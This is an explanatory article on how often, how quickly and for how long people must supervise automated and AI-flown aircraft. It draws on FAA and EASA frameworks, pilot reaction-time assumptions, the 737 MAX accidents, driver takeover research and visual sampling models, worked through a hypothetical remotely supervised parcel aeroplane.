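# How Often and How Long People Must Supervise Aircraft Flown by AI

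## What supervising an AI-flown aircraft involves

Supervising an automated aircraft means noticing when the software that flies it makes an error and correcting it in time. The supervisor may sit in the cockpit, fly in another aircraft, or work on the ground with a radio or satellite link. Some arrangements require the supervisor to watch constantly. In others, the supervisor checks every few minutes or responds only to alerts, and for some tasks nobody watches at all. How much supervision a flight needs depends mainly on how quickly trouble develops, how quickly a person can respond, and how much of the flying the software can do reliably. Regulators in the United States and Europe have each recently published a vocabulary for describing these arrangements, though part of the European one is still a draft.

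On a hypothetical two-hour flight, a single-engine aeroplane carries parcels between two regional airports with nobody on board. Its supervisor sits in an office and looks after no other aircraft, a supervisory ratio of 1:1. Before departure she checks the weather and the route, and confirms which airports the aeroplane could divert to. She watches the whole take-off. In cruise she compares the aeroplane's position, height and speed with the plan, checks the engine readings, fuel, nearby traffic and radio link, and talks to air traffic control. An hour in, she sees that a line of thunderstorms has grown across the route and that the aeroplane is still holding its planned track. She sends a new heading, then checks that the aeroplane has turned and that the new track is clear. She watches the final approach continuously, ready to command a go-around, in which the aeroplane abandons the landing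 and climbs away.

The new heading was an intervention, meaning any action by the supervisor that changes what the automation is doing. Taking over the controls would be another. During tests and early operations, the supervisor is often a safety pilot, who sits on board and can take over.

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA-led paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, explains why people must supervise software that can fly an aircraft. When designers hand a function to a machine, the machine has the authority to act but a person remains responsible for the outcome, so that person has to monitor the machine. This task did not exist when the pilot did the flying. The paper's example is an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The mode removes a difficult piece of handling, but depending on how it engages,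 the pilot may have to check the displays frequently to stay safe.

The person also deals with events that no designer foresaw. Neogi and colleagues cite figures on major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure for the malfunction existed. Pilots therefore sometimes have to improvise. The figures cover only incidents in which the pilots succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often people fail at the same job.

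The supervisor of the parcel flight also holds a legal position that the software does not. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, separates control authority from command authority. The software controls the aeroplane and the supervisor commands it. Under US rules, only the pilot in command may depart from the regulations to deal with an emergency in flight, and that pilot is accountable for the decision. The paper leaves open whether a pilot must exercise command in real time or could do so beforehand by configuring how the aircraft will react. Many designs already need some preset reaction of this kind, called contingency behaviour, which is what the aircraft does by itself (hold, turn back, land) when a problem requires a person and nobody responds.

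### Programmed autopilots and learned controllers

Conventional autopilots have flown aircraft for decades, but unlike AI, they follow rules that engineers wrote. If the aeroplane sinks below its selected height, a formula sets how far the nose comes up, and an engineer can trace the response to a line of code. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) states that a programmed machine, given stable inputs, does exactly what its programmers told it to do.

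To build a machine-learning controller, developers supply a large set of examples, or run the controller in a simulator and score the results. An algorithm adjusts the controller's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the rule that links a certain view of a runway to a certain movement of the controls.

Collision avoidance is one function that has gone through this change. TCAS, the established system that displays an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, uses logic that engineers designed around particular scenarios. For its successor, ACAS X, developers replaced that logic with weighted risk models produced through machine learning, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which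 keeps adapting. A supervisor's experience with a fixed controller stays valid from one flight to the next, while an adapting controller may behave differently a month later. The controller on the parcel aeroplane is fixed.

A pilot supervising an autopilot can study its modes and predict what each will do, but a learned controller has no comparable set of rules to study. *Human Factors Requirements* makes the strong claim that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow an AI's computations unless designers add a layer of explanation. The FAA's roadmap takes a more moderate view, treating difficulties between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems except where AI brings in risks that other automation might not. That view has some merit, since pilots also lose track of the modes of entirely rule-based autopilots.

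The contrast is stronger for engineers. Conventional methods of proving an aircraft system safe assume that its designer can explain every aspect of the design, and the FAA concedes that designers cannot readily do this for AI. Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), therefore said in the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning that it would at first accept the technology only outside the two most demanding assurance levels. Those levels cover items whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. On an airliner, that rules out giving a machine-learning controller sole control of the flight path.

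### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) starts from the principle that designers automate specific tasks, not whole aircraft. The FAA considers a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" too broad to base requirements on. Even "navigating" may need to be split into smaller tasks before anyone can specify what the automation and the pilot must each do. For each task, the FAA asks whether the automation can perform it, whether a pilot must monitor it, and whether a pilot can perform it instead.

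| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must a pilot monitor? | Can a pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it helps the pilot do it | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No, while it is operating | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

With assistive automation, the pilot monitors the task while doing it. Supervised automation does the task while the pilot watches for errors, and its design must allow the pilot to take over. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but the pilot does the task in any conditions the automation cannot handle. Someone or something must therefore detect when the conditions have changed, and the pilot must be available and in practice (the FAA warns that proficiency depends on how often pilots perform a task). Autonomous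 automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task, so it must identify and carry out suitable behaviour in every possible condition.

The parcel aeroplane has tasks in all four categories. Choosing a diversion airport is assistive, because software ranks the options and the supervisor picks one. Flying the route and landing are supervised. Moving fuel between the wing tanks is alternative, because nobody watches it but the supervisor switches tanks by remote command if a fuel sensor fails. Moving the ailerons and the elevator, the hinged surfaces that roll and pitch the aeroplane, is autonomous. The supervisor can send a heading or a height but cannot move the surfaces herself.

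So an aeroplane that most people would call closely supervised contains an autonomous task at the lowest layer of its controls. The FAA does not object to this in principle, and its framework mentions autonomous control automation as one way to make an aircraft simpler to operate.

A task that the designers classed as supervised can become autonomous if the radio link fails. If the link drops on final approach, the supervisor can neither see the landing go wrong nor take over. The FAA defines an autonomous task as one that runs without supervision and without any means of takeover, so the landing meets that definition until the link returns. The designers must therefore either show that the software can land safely alone or provide a contingency behaviour that does not depend on the supervisor.

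Sorting by task also has a drawback, because one person supervises all the tasks together. The FAA acknowledges that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can become a significant risk, since the pilot has to predict what they will all do early enough to intervene.

### The European levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by their authority, meaning their ability to make decisions without someone else's approval. Its 2024 concept paper has six levels, from 1A to 3B. The newest version of the scheme, which EASA (2026) presented to a conference of civil aviation directors in September, adds a seventh, Level 0.

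| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the person using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None stated |
| 1A | Supports a person in gathering and analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a person in making a decision | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises and can intervene in every action | Partial |
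| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it for safety | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Not applicable |

EASA's examples of Level 2A include an automatic landing that the pilot can break off at any moment. In its Level 2B example, a "virtual co-pilot" shares out tasks with the human pilot as the flight goes on. In its Level 3A example, an operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight when an alert comes up.

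The upper levels are the least settled. The 2024 paper gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. A draft of the next issue, released in June 2026 with comments open until 12 August, extends to Level 3 and to operations in which the person is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, also known as monitoring by exception, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the watching person. If that summary is right, delegated oversight involves no supervisor in the ordinary sense, so it is odd that, as the post reports, it is offered as a way to meet the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act.

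A concept paper is not binding. In November 2025, EASA published a formal rulemaking proposal that prepares requirements for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

The European levels do not correspond exactly to the American categories. EASA classifies only systems that contain AI, so a rule-based autopilot has no level, whereas the FAA's categories cover all kinds of automation. The two agencies also give nearly opposite advice about how finely to divide the work. The FAA suggests breaking a task into smaller ones, but EASA warns applicants against dividing a system into low-level functions, because users were never meant to oversee some of them and counting those would make the level too high. For example, if a learned controller moves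 the parcel aeroplane's control surfaces, that counts as a separate, autonomous task under the FAA's method. Under EASA's, it is part of flying the aeroplane, which is Level 2 because the supervisor can intervene throughout.

EASA also assigns a single level to the whole system, the highest it reaches. Suppose the parcel company lets its supervisor ignore the aeroplane in cruise until an alert sounds. The system then becomes 3A, even if she still watches every landing from start to finish. The FAA's task-by-task description gives a better picture of what she does minute by minute.

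The agencies also disagree about language. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", but the FAA tells designers to avoid the word "teaming", arguing that it gives pilots a false picture of what a tool can do.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the wider debate uses older terms based on "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the system waits for their decision before acting, on the loop when the system acts without waiting but the person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop when they have no part in the cycle while it runs. On the parcel flight, the supervisor is in the loop for choosing a diversion airport, on the loop for the landing, and out of the loop for moving the control surfaces.

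Writers do not use these phrases consistently. Blanks and colleagues write "over-the-loop" for a person who monitors automation that may act without approval. EASA distinguishes Level 3A from 3B by whether a person is present "in the loop of operations", although most other writers would describe a 3A supervisor, who acts only on alerts, as "on the loop". In human-factors research, "out of the loop" also describes a supervisor who is supposed to be watching the automation but has lost track of what it is doing, and so takes over badly.

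That second meaning exposes the weakness of all three phrases, which describe a person's position in the organisation but not whether they can do anything useful from it. EASA makes much the same point in its conference paper, saying that putting a human in the loop is not enough unless they have a workable role, including training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover.

### Three separate questions about time

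Whether a role is workable depends largely on time, but neither the FAA's categories nor EASA's levels specify a number of seconds. "Supervised" means that a pilot must monitor, but it does not specify whether one glance a minute is enough. A demand for "constant supervision" is similarly vague because it combines three questions that have different answers.

The monitoring interval is the time between a supervisor's looks at an aircraft. It is close to zero when she watches a landing and may be much longer in cruise. Under monitoring by exception, there is no regular interval, and she relies on alerts to know when to look.

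How fast the supervisor must act depends on the time available, which runs from the start of a problem to the last moment when a correction would still work. Her response time runs from when she notices the problem to when her correction takes effect, including any delay on the radio link. The time she takes to notice the problem and her response time must together fit within the time available, so the less often she looks, the faster she must be able to respond.

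The watch duration is the time one person supervises without a break. It can be shorter than the flight, because supervisors can hand over to one another. A Penn State team whose work Neogi and colleagues review discussed such handovers for a small delivery drone that stays out of its remote operator's sight for the whole trip. Neogi and colleagues also note that the much-cited Fitts report on the abilities of people and machines described people as poor passive monitors, which is a narrower claim than the common belief that people monitor badly.

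How often a person must check an aircraft, how quickly they must react, and how long they must supervise it can vary independently. A safety pilot on a test landing must watch continuously and react within seconds, but only for minutes. Someone on call for a fleet of drones might not look at any of them for an hour and still have to act quickly when an alert sounds.

For the parcel aeroplane the assumed numbers are as follows; none of them comes from a real aircraft.

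| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Length of flight | 2 hours |
| Problems that need a person | 1 in 50 flight hours |
| Time available in cruise | 90 seconds |
| Time available on final approach | 15 seconds |
| Response time | 12 seconds |

A problem needs a person when the automation will not correct it by itself, whether or not an alert sounds. At a rate of one such problem every 50 hours, the supervisor faces one on about one flight in 25. If she handles two flights each working day, that is roughly one every two and a half weeks, and she cannot predict when. Her 12-second response leaves a wide margin in cruise but takes up most of the available time on final approach, so there she has to notice the problem almost as soon as it starts.

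## How much time a person has to step in, and how much a person needs

A supervisor can rescue a flight only if she meets one condition:

time to notice + response time ≤ time available

When the parcel aeroplane is in cruise, a person has 90 seconds to step in. Responding takes 12 seconds, which leaves 78 seconds to notice the problem, long enough to read a weather report between looks at the aeroplane. On final approach, the person has only 15 seconds to step in, which leaves 3 seconds to notice the problem.

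The 12 seconds might consist of 5 to decide, 3 to enter the command, 1 for the radio link and 3 for the aeroplane to start turning or climbing. Engineers can shorten some of these. A single go-around button would save most of the 3 seconds for entering the command, and each second saved gives her one more second to notice the problem. If the link runs through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, engineers can't cut its delay below about half a second, because the picture takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach her and her command takes another quarter of a second to get back, before any processing.

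### What regulators assume about pilots

Regulators set figures for how quickly pilots react long before anyone proposed AI pilots, because they approve an autopilot only if the crew can recover from its failures. The FAA's guidance on airliner autopilots, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes how to test this. Engineers insert a fault and wait until a pilot flying without an outside view could be expected to recognise it. The test pilot begins the recovery only after a further assumed reaction time.

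The figures below apply to a "hardover", a sudden failure in which the autopilot drives a control hard to one side. The totals are sums of the individual figures.

| Phase of flight | Shortest normal recognition time | Assumed reaction time | Total before recovery begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring flight | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
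| Last part of the landing (for example, below 80 feet) | 1 s | None | 1 s |

These totals end when the pilot starts to act, whereas the parcel supervisor's 12 seconds run until the correction takes effect. Even so, the gap is large. The airline pilot feels the aeroplane lurch, has the controls within reach and doesn't depend on a radio link.

The assumed reaction time gets shorter near the ground because the FAA expects pilots to pay closer attention there. A 1968 FAA circular already used three seconds for cruise and one second for low approaches, on the grounds that procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. That justification doesn't apply to a supervisor who waits for alerts instead of monitoring continuously, so a designer couldn't rely on it to use the three-second figure for one.

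The assumed recognition and reaction times also determine where pilots may use the autopilot. To find the lowest height for its use on an approach, engineers introduce the worst relevant failure, add these times, and measure how far the aeroplane sinks before a gentle recovery takes effect. They compare the aeroplane's path with a sloping boundary that keeps a margin above obstacles. If the assumed reaction time is longer, the aeroplane loses more height, so the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot earlier.

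In a slow failure, or "slowover", the autopilot lets the aeroplane drift instead of throwing it to one side. The FAA accepts that an altitude alert will reveal a vertical drift in cruise, but warns that the crew may not recognise a sideways drift for a significant period without a bank-angle alert. On an approach with a radio glide path, the crew may not recognise the failure until the needle has moved by one dot on the display, although in smooth air they may recognise it at half a dot or less.

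A slow failure gives the crew more time to step in but fewer signs that they need to. AIN's trade-press article *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes an aeroplane that leaves its intended path so gradually that it is already slow and close to a stall when the pilots realise. Ice can cause this. As it builds up on the wings, the autopilot compensates, which hides the change until the autopilot disconnects and leaves the pilots with an aeroplane that is hard to control. An extra minute doesn't help much if nothing on the display draws the pilots' attention during that time.

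### Collision-avoidance commands

TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system, does most of the noticing of collision threats for the pilot. It calculates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Aircraft 10 km apart and closing at 400 metres per second have 25 seconds. TCAS usually first issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilot look for the other aircraft and prepare for a command. If the danger persists, it issues a command to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, roughly 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, depending on altitude.

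According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS, the system's calculations assume that the pilot starts to manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first command and within 2.5 seconds of any later one. The pilot is also supposed to pull harder on later commands. The shorter figure seems reasonable for someone who is already following a command, but pilots may take longer in either case. A delayed response can significantly reduce the protection or cancel it, according to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

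A prompt response can also be wrong. One TCAS command, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always required the pilot to climb or descend less steeply. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports that monitoring in Europe found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. The remedy, described in the FAA's booklet, was to replace the command with "Level off, level off", which is harder to misread. Faster reactions would not have helped those pilots, and measuring only their response times would have counted some of their mistakes as good responses.

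### Remote pilots and traffic

A remote pilot has more to do than an airline crew responding to a TCAS alert. She can't look out of the window for the other aircraft, and if there is time she should agree the manoeuvre with air traffic control first. Detect-and-avoid systems, which find nearby traffic for her and display ways around it, have to allow for this.

The US standard for these systems, DO-365 from the standards body RTCA, uses two main kinds of alert. A corrective alert leaves time to talk to the controller, and must come on average at least 55 seconds before the aircraft would get closer than the standard permits. A warning alert calls for an immediate manoeuvre, and must come on average at least 25 seconds before that point. These times allow for the whole sequence, including the turn itself, and are not measurements of how fast pilots react. The parcel supervisor's 12 seconds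 would take up about half of the 25 seconds.

NASA ran simulations to support this standard. Pilots at ground control stations flew an unmanned aircraft while other traffic came into conflict with it, and researchers recorded how long the pilots took to begin responding, to enter a new route or heading, and to send it. Pilots responded faster and kept their distance from traffic more reliably when the display marked which headings or heights were safe than when it showed only the traffic. Remote pilots spend most of their response time deciding what to do and entering data, and a better display can help with both.

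### The 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, crews did not react as had been assumed. A function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) adjusted the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false sensor reading triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aeroplanes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

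According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing justified the design by assuming that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command and act against it immediately. This assumption matched FAA guidance. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tailplane as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the fault's other effects, which on the accident flights included disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a control column that shook to warn of a stall.

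The House Transportation Committee (2020) found internal Boeing data showing that one of the company's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to a runaway tailplane in a simulator, and had called the condition "catastrophic". CBS News dates the test data to 2012. A single trial is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it should have prompted more trials. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing instead assumed pilots would react within 4 seconds. That assumption helped to put the failure in the "major" category, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and has weaker safety requirements. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the early trials.

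The difference between 4 and 10 seconds matters because the fault keeps growing. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities. At that rate, it moves about 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds and 2.7 degrees in 10. The panel also found that the backup handwheel for moving the tailplane becomes harder to turn as the tailplane's displacement and the aircraft's speed increase. A pilot who responds late therefore has to correct a larger error with more effort, which can delay the correction further.

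Countering a symptom and diagnosing its cause take very different amounts of time, but Boeing used a single figure for both. Slow reactions alone do not explain the crashes. The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 nose-down commands over about six minutes, though not fully in the last few cases, but they did not identify the cause and switch off the electric drive to the tailplane. A different crew, flying the same aeroplane with the same fault on its previous flight, switched off the drive after several automatic commands and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched it off too, but by then the aeroplane was pushing its nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.

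After the first accident, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure for pilots, but it did not prevent the second. The FAA's review (2022) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the tailplane among the safety issues. The lasting change was a redesign of MCAS, which now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the wing angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the tailplane so far that the pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the control column. Safety therefore depends much less on how quickly the pilots react.

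The general assumptions about how quickly pilots respond have been harder to fix. The international panel asked the FAA to review both Boeing's 4-second assumption and the fixed 3 seconds in the certification rules. It also warned that pilots may take "significantly longer" than test guidance suggests, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019). The NTSB asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions with all the alerts a real failure would set off. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to integrate human factors better into its regulation.

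Progress since then looks slow. In May 2023, an industry working group was still trying to start a discussion with regulators about the human-factors recommendations, according to GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) list checking manufacturers' response-time assumptions as a research gap, and caution that a response time measured in one situation does not generalise well to others. If they are right, replacing 4 seconds with 10 throughout the rules would repeat the mistake of applying one response time to every situation.

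### Why an average is the wrong design value

Response times vary from person to person and from one occasion to the next. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a confused or distracted person can take several times longer than usual. The distribution is therefore right-skewed, meaning it has a long tail of slow responses.

Suppose the parcel company times ten responses by its supervisors and gets 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 13, 17 and 28 seconds, an average of 12. If the company designs for the average, it will wrongly conclude that a supervisor who notices a problem within 3 seconds can always correct it in the 15 seconds available during a landing. If noticing takes 3 seconds, the correction would arrive too late in three of the ten cases, and in two of those it would be too late even if the supervisor noticed the problem instantly. In cruise, with 90 seconds available, even the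 28-second response leaves 62 seconds for noticing.

The company should therefore choose a time within which nearly all people respond. The worse the consequences of a late response, the closer to "all" this should be. The 12 seconds in the parcel example is such a value, not an average. Ten trials would be far too few to establish it, because a small test is most likely to miss the slow responses, which matter most. Trials in which participants expect a failure also measure people at their most alert.

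### What studies of drivers can add

Researchers have measured many more responses in cars than in automated aircraft. Some automated cars let the driver do something else until the system reaches its limits and issues a request to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input.

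One analysis they cite covers 520 cases from the literature, with average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took over more slowly in dense traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Liang and colleagues confirm that the distributions of takeover times are typically right-skewed and warn against designing for the mean.

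They also separate the time a driver needs to take over from the time the car should allow. In the studies they compare, the average takeover time is 2.65 seconds, and the recommended allowance is on average 6 seconds longer. The studies used different scenarios and different standards of success, so these figures are only a rough guide. The extra seconds are needed because a driver who has just touched the brake has not yet avoided the obstacle. More time is not always better, though, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

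Much of the evidence from driving does not carry over to aircraft. A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem, whereas the parcel supervisor may have to notice one without an alert. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so she cannot brake and stop as a driver often can. A remote supervisor also has only a screen and a delayed link, while a driver feels the car move and has the wheel and pedals within reach. But in cruise she often has far more time to respond than a driver on a motorway, and pilots train for emergencies in a way most drivers do not.

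In 1,143 takeovers reported by car manufacturers, the average time was about 1.14 seconds by Liang and colleagues' calculation, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the literature. They treat the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators. Training may also explain part of it, because the people in the manufacturers' cars were largely test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, which makes them more like safety pilots than ordinary motorists. Neither average should be used in an aircraft design. The findings that should transfer are the long tail of takeover times, the effect of a complicated situation, and the need to allow time for the correction as well as the first movement.

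### When no person is fast enough

Sometimes a supervisor needs more time to respond than is available, and watching more closely doesn't help. If a gust upsets the parcel aeroplane 5 seconds before touchdown, a supervisor who needs 12 seconds to respond can't respond in time, even if she is watching the screen when it happens.

Fighter pilots face the same problem when they fly fast near the ground. A pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness and be unable to act for about 20 seconds. If the aircraft is 1,600 metres up and descending at 200 metres per second, it hits the ground in 8 seconds. Other pilots stay conscious but lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

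The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's approval, although the pilot can override it. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the system recovered the aircraft while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to pull up.

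One reason for a system to act without consent is that an unconscious pilot can't give it. Another is that, when the pilot is awake, acting without consent can reduce false alarms as well as save time. A system that asks first has to ask early enough for the pilot to answer. In low-level flying, it would raise the alarm in many situations that the pilot has under control, and pilots would learn to ignore it or switch it off. A system that acts alone can wait until the last moment, when the aircraft's movement is much less likely to be a deliberate manoeuvre.

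The objection to a system that acts without consent is that it may be wrong, as MCAS was when false readings led it to push two aeroplanes towards the ground. The designers of the F-16 system took this risk seriously enough to rank "do no harm" above preventing collisions. The F-16 system's recovery is also brief and moves the aircraft away from the ground, whereas the original MCAS could repeat its command every few seconds and make the situation worse each time.

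An automatic function can be worth having even if it causes some harm. The FAA's booklet on TCAS acknowledges that the system will cause some critical near-collisions, but estimates that the total with TCAS is less than a tenth of what it would be without it. This estimate is not direct evidence for letting software act alone, because TCAS usually relies on a pilot to carry out its commands. But the same comparison applies to software that acts alone, so the accidents it causes have to be weighed against those it prevents.

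That comparison has to include the people who deal with the function's own failures. MCAS acted without pilot input, but when it acted wrongly, a pilot had to respond within seconds. Letting a function act alone means that no person has to respond in time to the emergency it was built to handle, but someone does have to respond in time when it malfunctions. Designers can make this easier by cross-checking sensors, limiting how far and how often the function acts, and leaving the person enough control to overcome it.

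This suggests that the parcel aeroplane should be able to go around automatically in the last 12 seconds before touchdown, when the supervisor's command would arrive too late. An unnecessary go-around uses some fuel and a few minutes, while missing a necessary one could destroy the aeroplane. But a faulty sensor might trigger go-arounds repeatedly until the fuel ran low. The designers could allow one automatic go-around and then have the aeroplane climb to a safe height and hold, giving the supervisor time to find out what is wrong.

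## How often a supervisor must look

In cruise, the parcel supervisor has 78 seconds to notice a problem, so she can't safely look away for much longer. In the 1950s, researchers began studying how often people need to look, starting with a simpler case in which a person watches several dials whose pointers never stop moving.

### Senders's sampling rule

The human-factors researcher John Senders took his rule for how often a person should look at a dial from communications engineering. If a signal contains no variation faster than W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. A person should therefore look at a dial at least twice in each cycle of its fastest change. If the fastest swings in the parcel aeroplane's engine temperature take four minutes from peak to peak, the supervisor must read it at least every two minutes, because with longer gaps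 she could miss a peak.

Designers can also use the rule to estimate workload. A look at an aircraft instrument lasts about 0.4 seconds on average, including the time to move the eyes, so a person can look about 2.5 times per second. A person who must look more often than that to monitor all the instruments falls behind.

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) describes a test of the rule, conducted for NASA. Five high-school students each watched six dials and pressed a switch whenever a pointer went more than 40 units from zero. The slowest pointer's fastest swings took about 33 seconds, and the quickest pointer's took about 2 seconds. Together the dials required 2.4 looks per second, nearly a full load. After the students had ten hours of practice, the researchers filmed their eyes.

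Equipment faults left only three students for the main analysis. They looked more often at the faster dials, as the rule predicts, but the increase was too shallow. For each extra cycle per second, they added 1.34 looks per second instead of 2. The slowest dial needed a look about every 17 seconds and got one every 4.5 seconds, while the fastest needed one about every second and got one every 1.2 seconds. (These rates include an estimate of repeat looks at the same dial, which the film could not show.)

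Senders and his colleagues offer forgetting as one explanation. A student who has since read several other dials may forget what the slow one showed and have to look again, even though it has hardly moved. A display that shows the last few minutes of readings might save the parcel supervisor some of those looks.

Because of one of the faults, the fastest dial was dead throughout one student's filmed session. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth. It was sensible to stop checking a dead dial, but a supervisor might also stop checking a reading that has frozen because its sensor has failed.

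### Looking sooner after a worrying reading

The sampling rule gives the number of looks needed to reconstruct a signal, but the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. An earlier four-dial version of the experiment had matched the rule more closely. Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, call that match "somewhat fortuitous", because all the signals had the same power and the same limit. A pointer that moved quickly but rarely came near its limit would have needed fewer looks than the rule gives.

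Elkind, one of Senders's co-authors, worked out how the wait before the next look should depend on the last reading. Suppose turbulence pushes the parcel aeroplane above and below its planned height with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the correlation between one height error and a later one fades with a time constant of 60 seconds. The supervisor wants no more than about a 1 in 740 chance that the aeroplane will be over 50 metres too high when she next looks. If the last error was Y metres, she can wait t seconds, where

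r × Y + 3 × 20 × √(1 − r²) = 50, and r = e^(−t/60)

The first term is the height error the supervisor should expect after t seconds. The second is a margin of three standard deviations for error she can't predict, and it grows with the time since her last reading.

| Last height error | Longest wait before the next look |
|---|---|
| None | 36 seconds |
| 20 metres too high | 11 seconds |
| 40 metres too high | 1 second |

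A fixed interval between looks would therefore be too long when the aeroplane is near its limit and needlessly short when it is not. It is harder to tell from Senders's original experiments whether people adjust their looks in this way, because he did not record the pointer positions in step with the eye movements. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) point this out in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, in which they repeated and extended his work with modern eye-tracking equipment.

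Baron and Kleinman also object that the sampling models treat each instrument as unrelated to the others and leave out the operator's own control actions. Neither simplification suits an aeroplane. Height and speed often change together, so a supervisor who checks one learns something about the other. After she sends a new heading, she needs to check soon that the aeroplane has turned, even if nothing had changed for the previous hour.

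### The cost of looking

Every look also takes time from other work, such as reading weather reports or talking to a controller. In 1970 the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan published a method for choosing the interval between looks that best balances the benefit of looking against the time it takes. In his model, a supervisor resets the controls at each look, using the best information she has, and leaves them alone until the next look. The settings become less suitable as time passes.

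To estimate the value of a look, the supervisor considers what it might show and how much her response to each possibility would improve the outcome, then averages those gains, weighted by probability. If there is a 10% chance that the heading needs correcting, and a correction would improve the outcome by 20 points on some scale, a look is worth 2 points on average. Looking is worthwhile if its burden is less than 2 points on the same scale.

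The same reasoning gives the best interval between looks. Suppose the wind keeps shifting, which changes the best heading for the parcel aeroplane. Each look takes supervisor time worth 1 point. The loss from an out-of-date heading is zero just after a look, then rises steadily to 0.5 points per minute after one minute and 1 point per minute after two. If she looks every T minutes, the average loss is 1/T points per minute from looking and 0.25T points per minute from out-of-date headings.

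| Interval | Cost of looks, per minute | Cost of out-of-date headings, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 minutes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 minutes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 8 minutes | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 |

The best interval is two minutes. It grows with the square root of the cost of each look, so if each look cost four times as much, the best interval would only double, to four minutes. The total cost also changes slowly near its lowest point, so the supervisor loses little by looking somewhat too often or too seldom.

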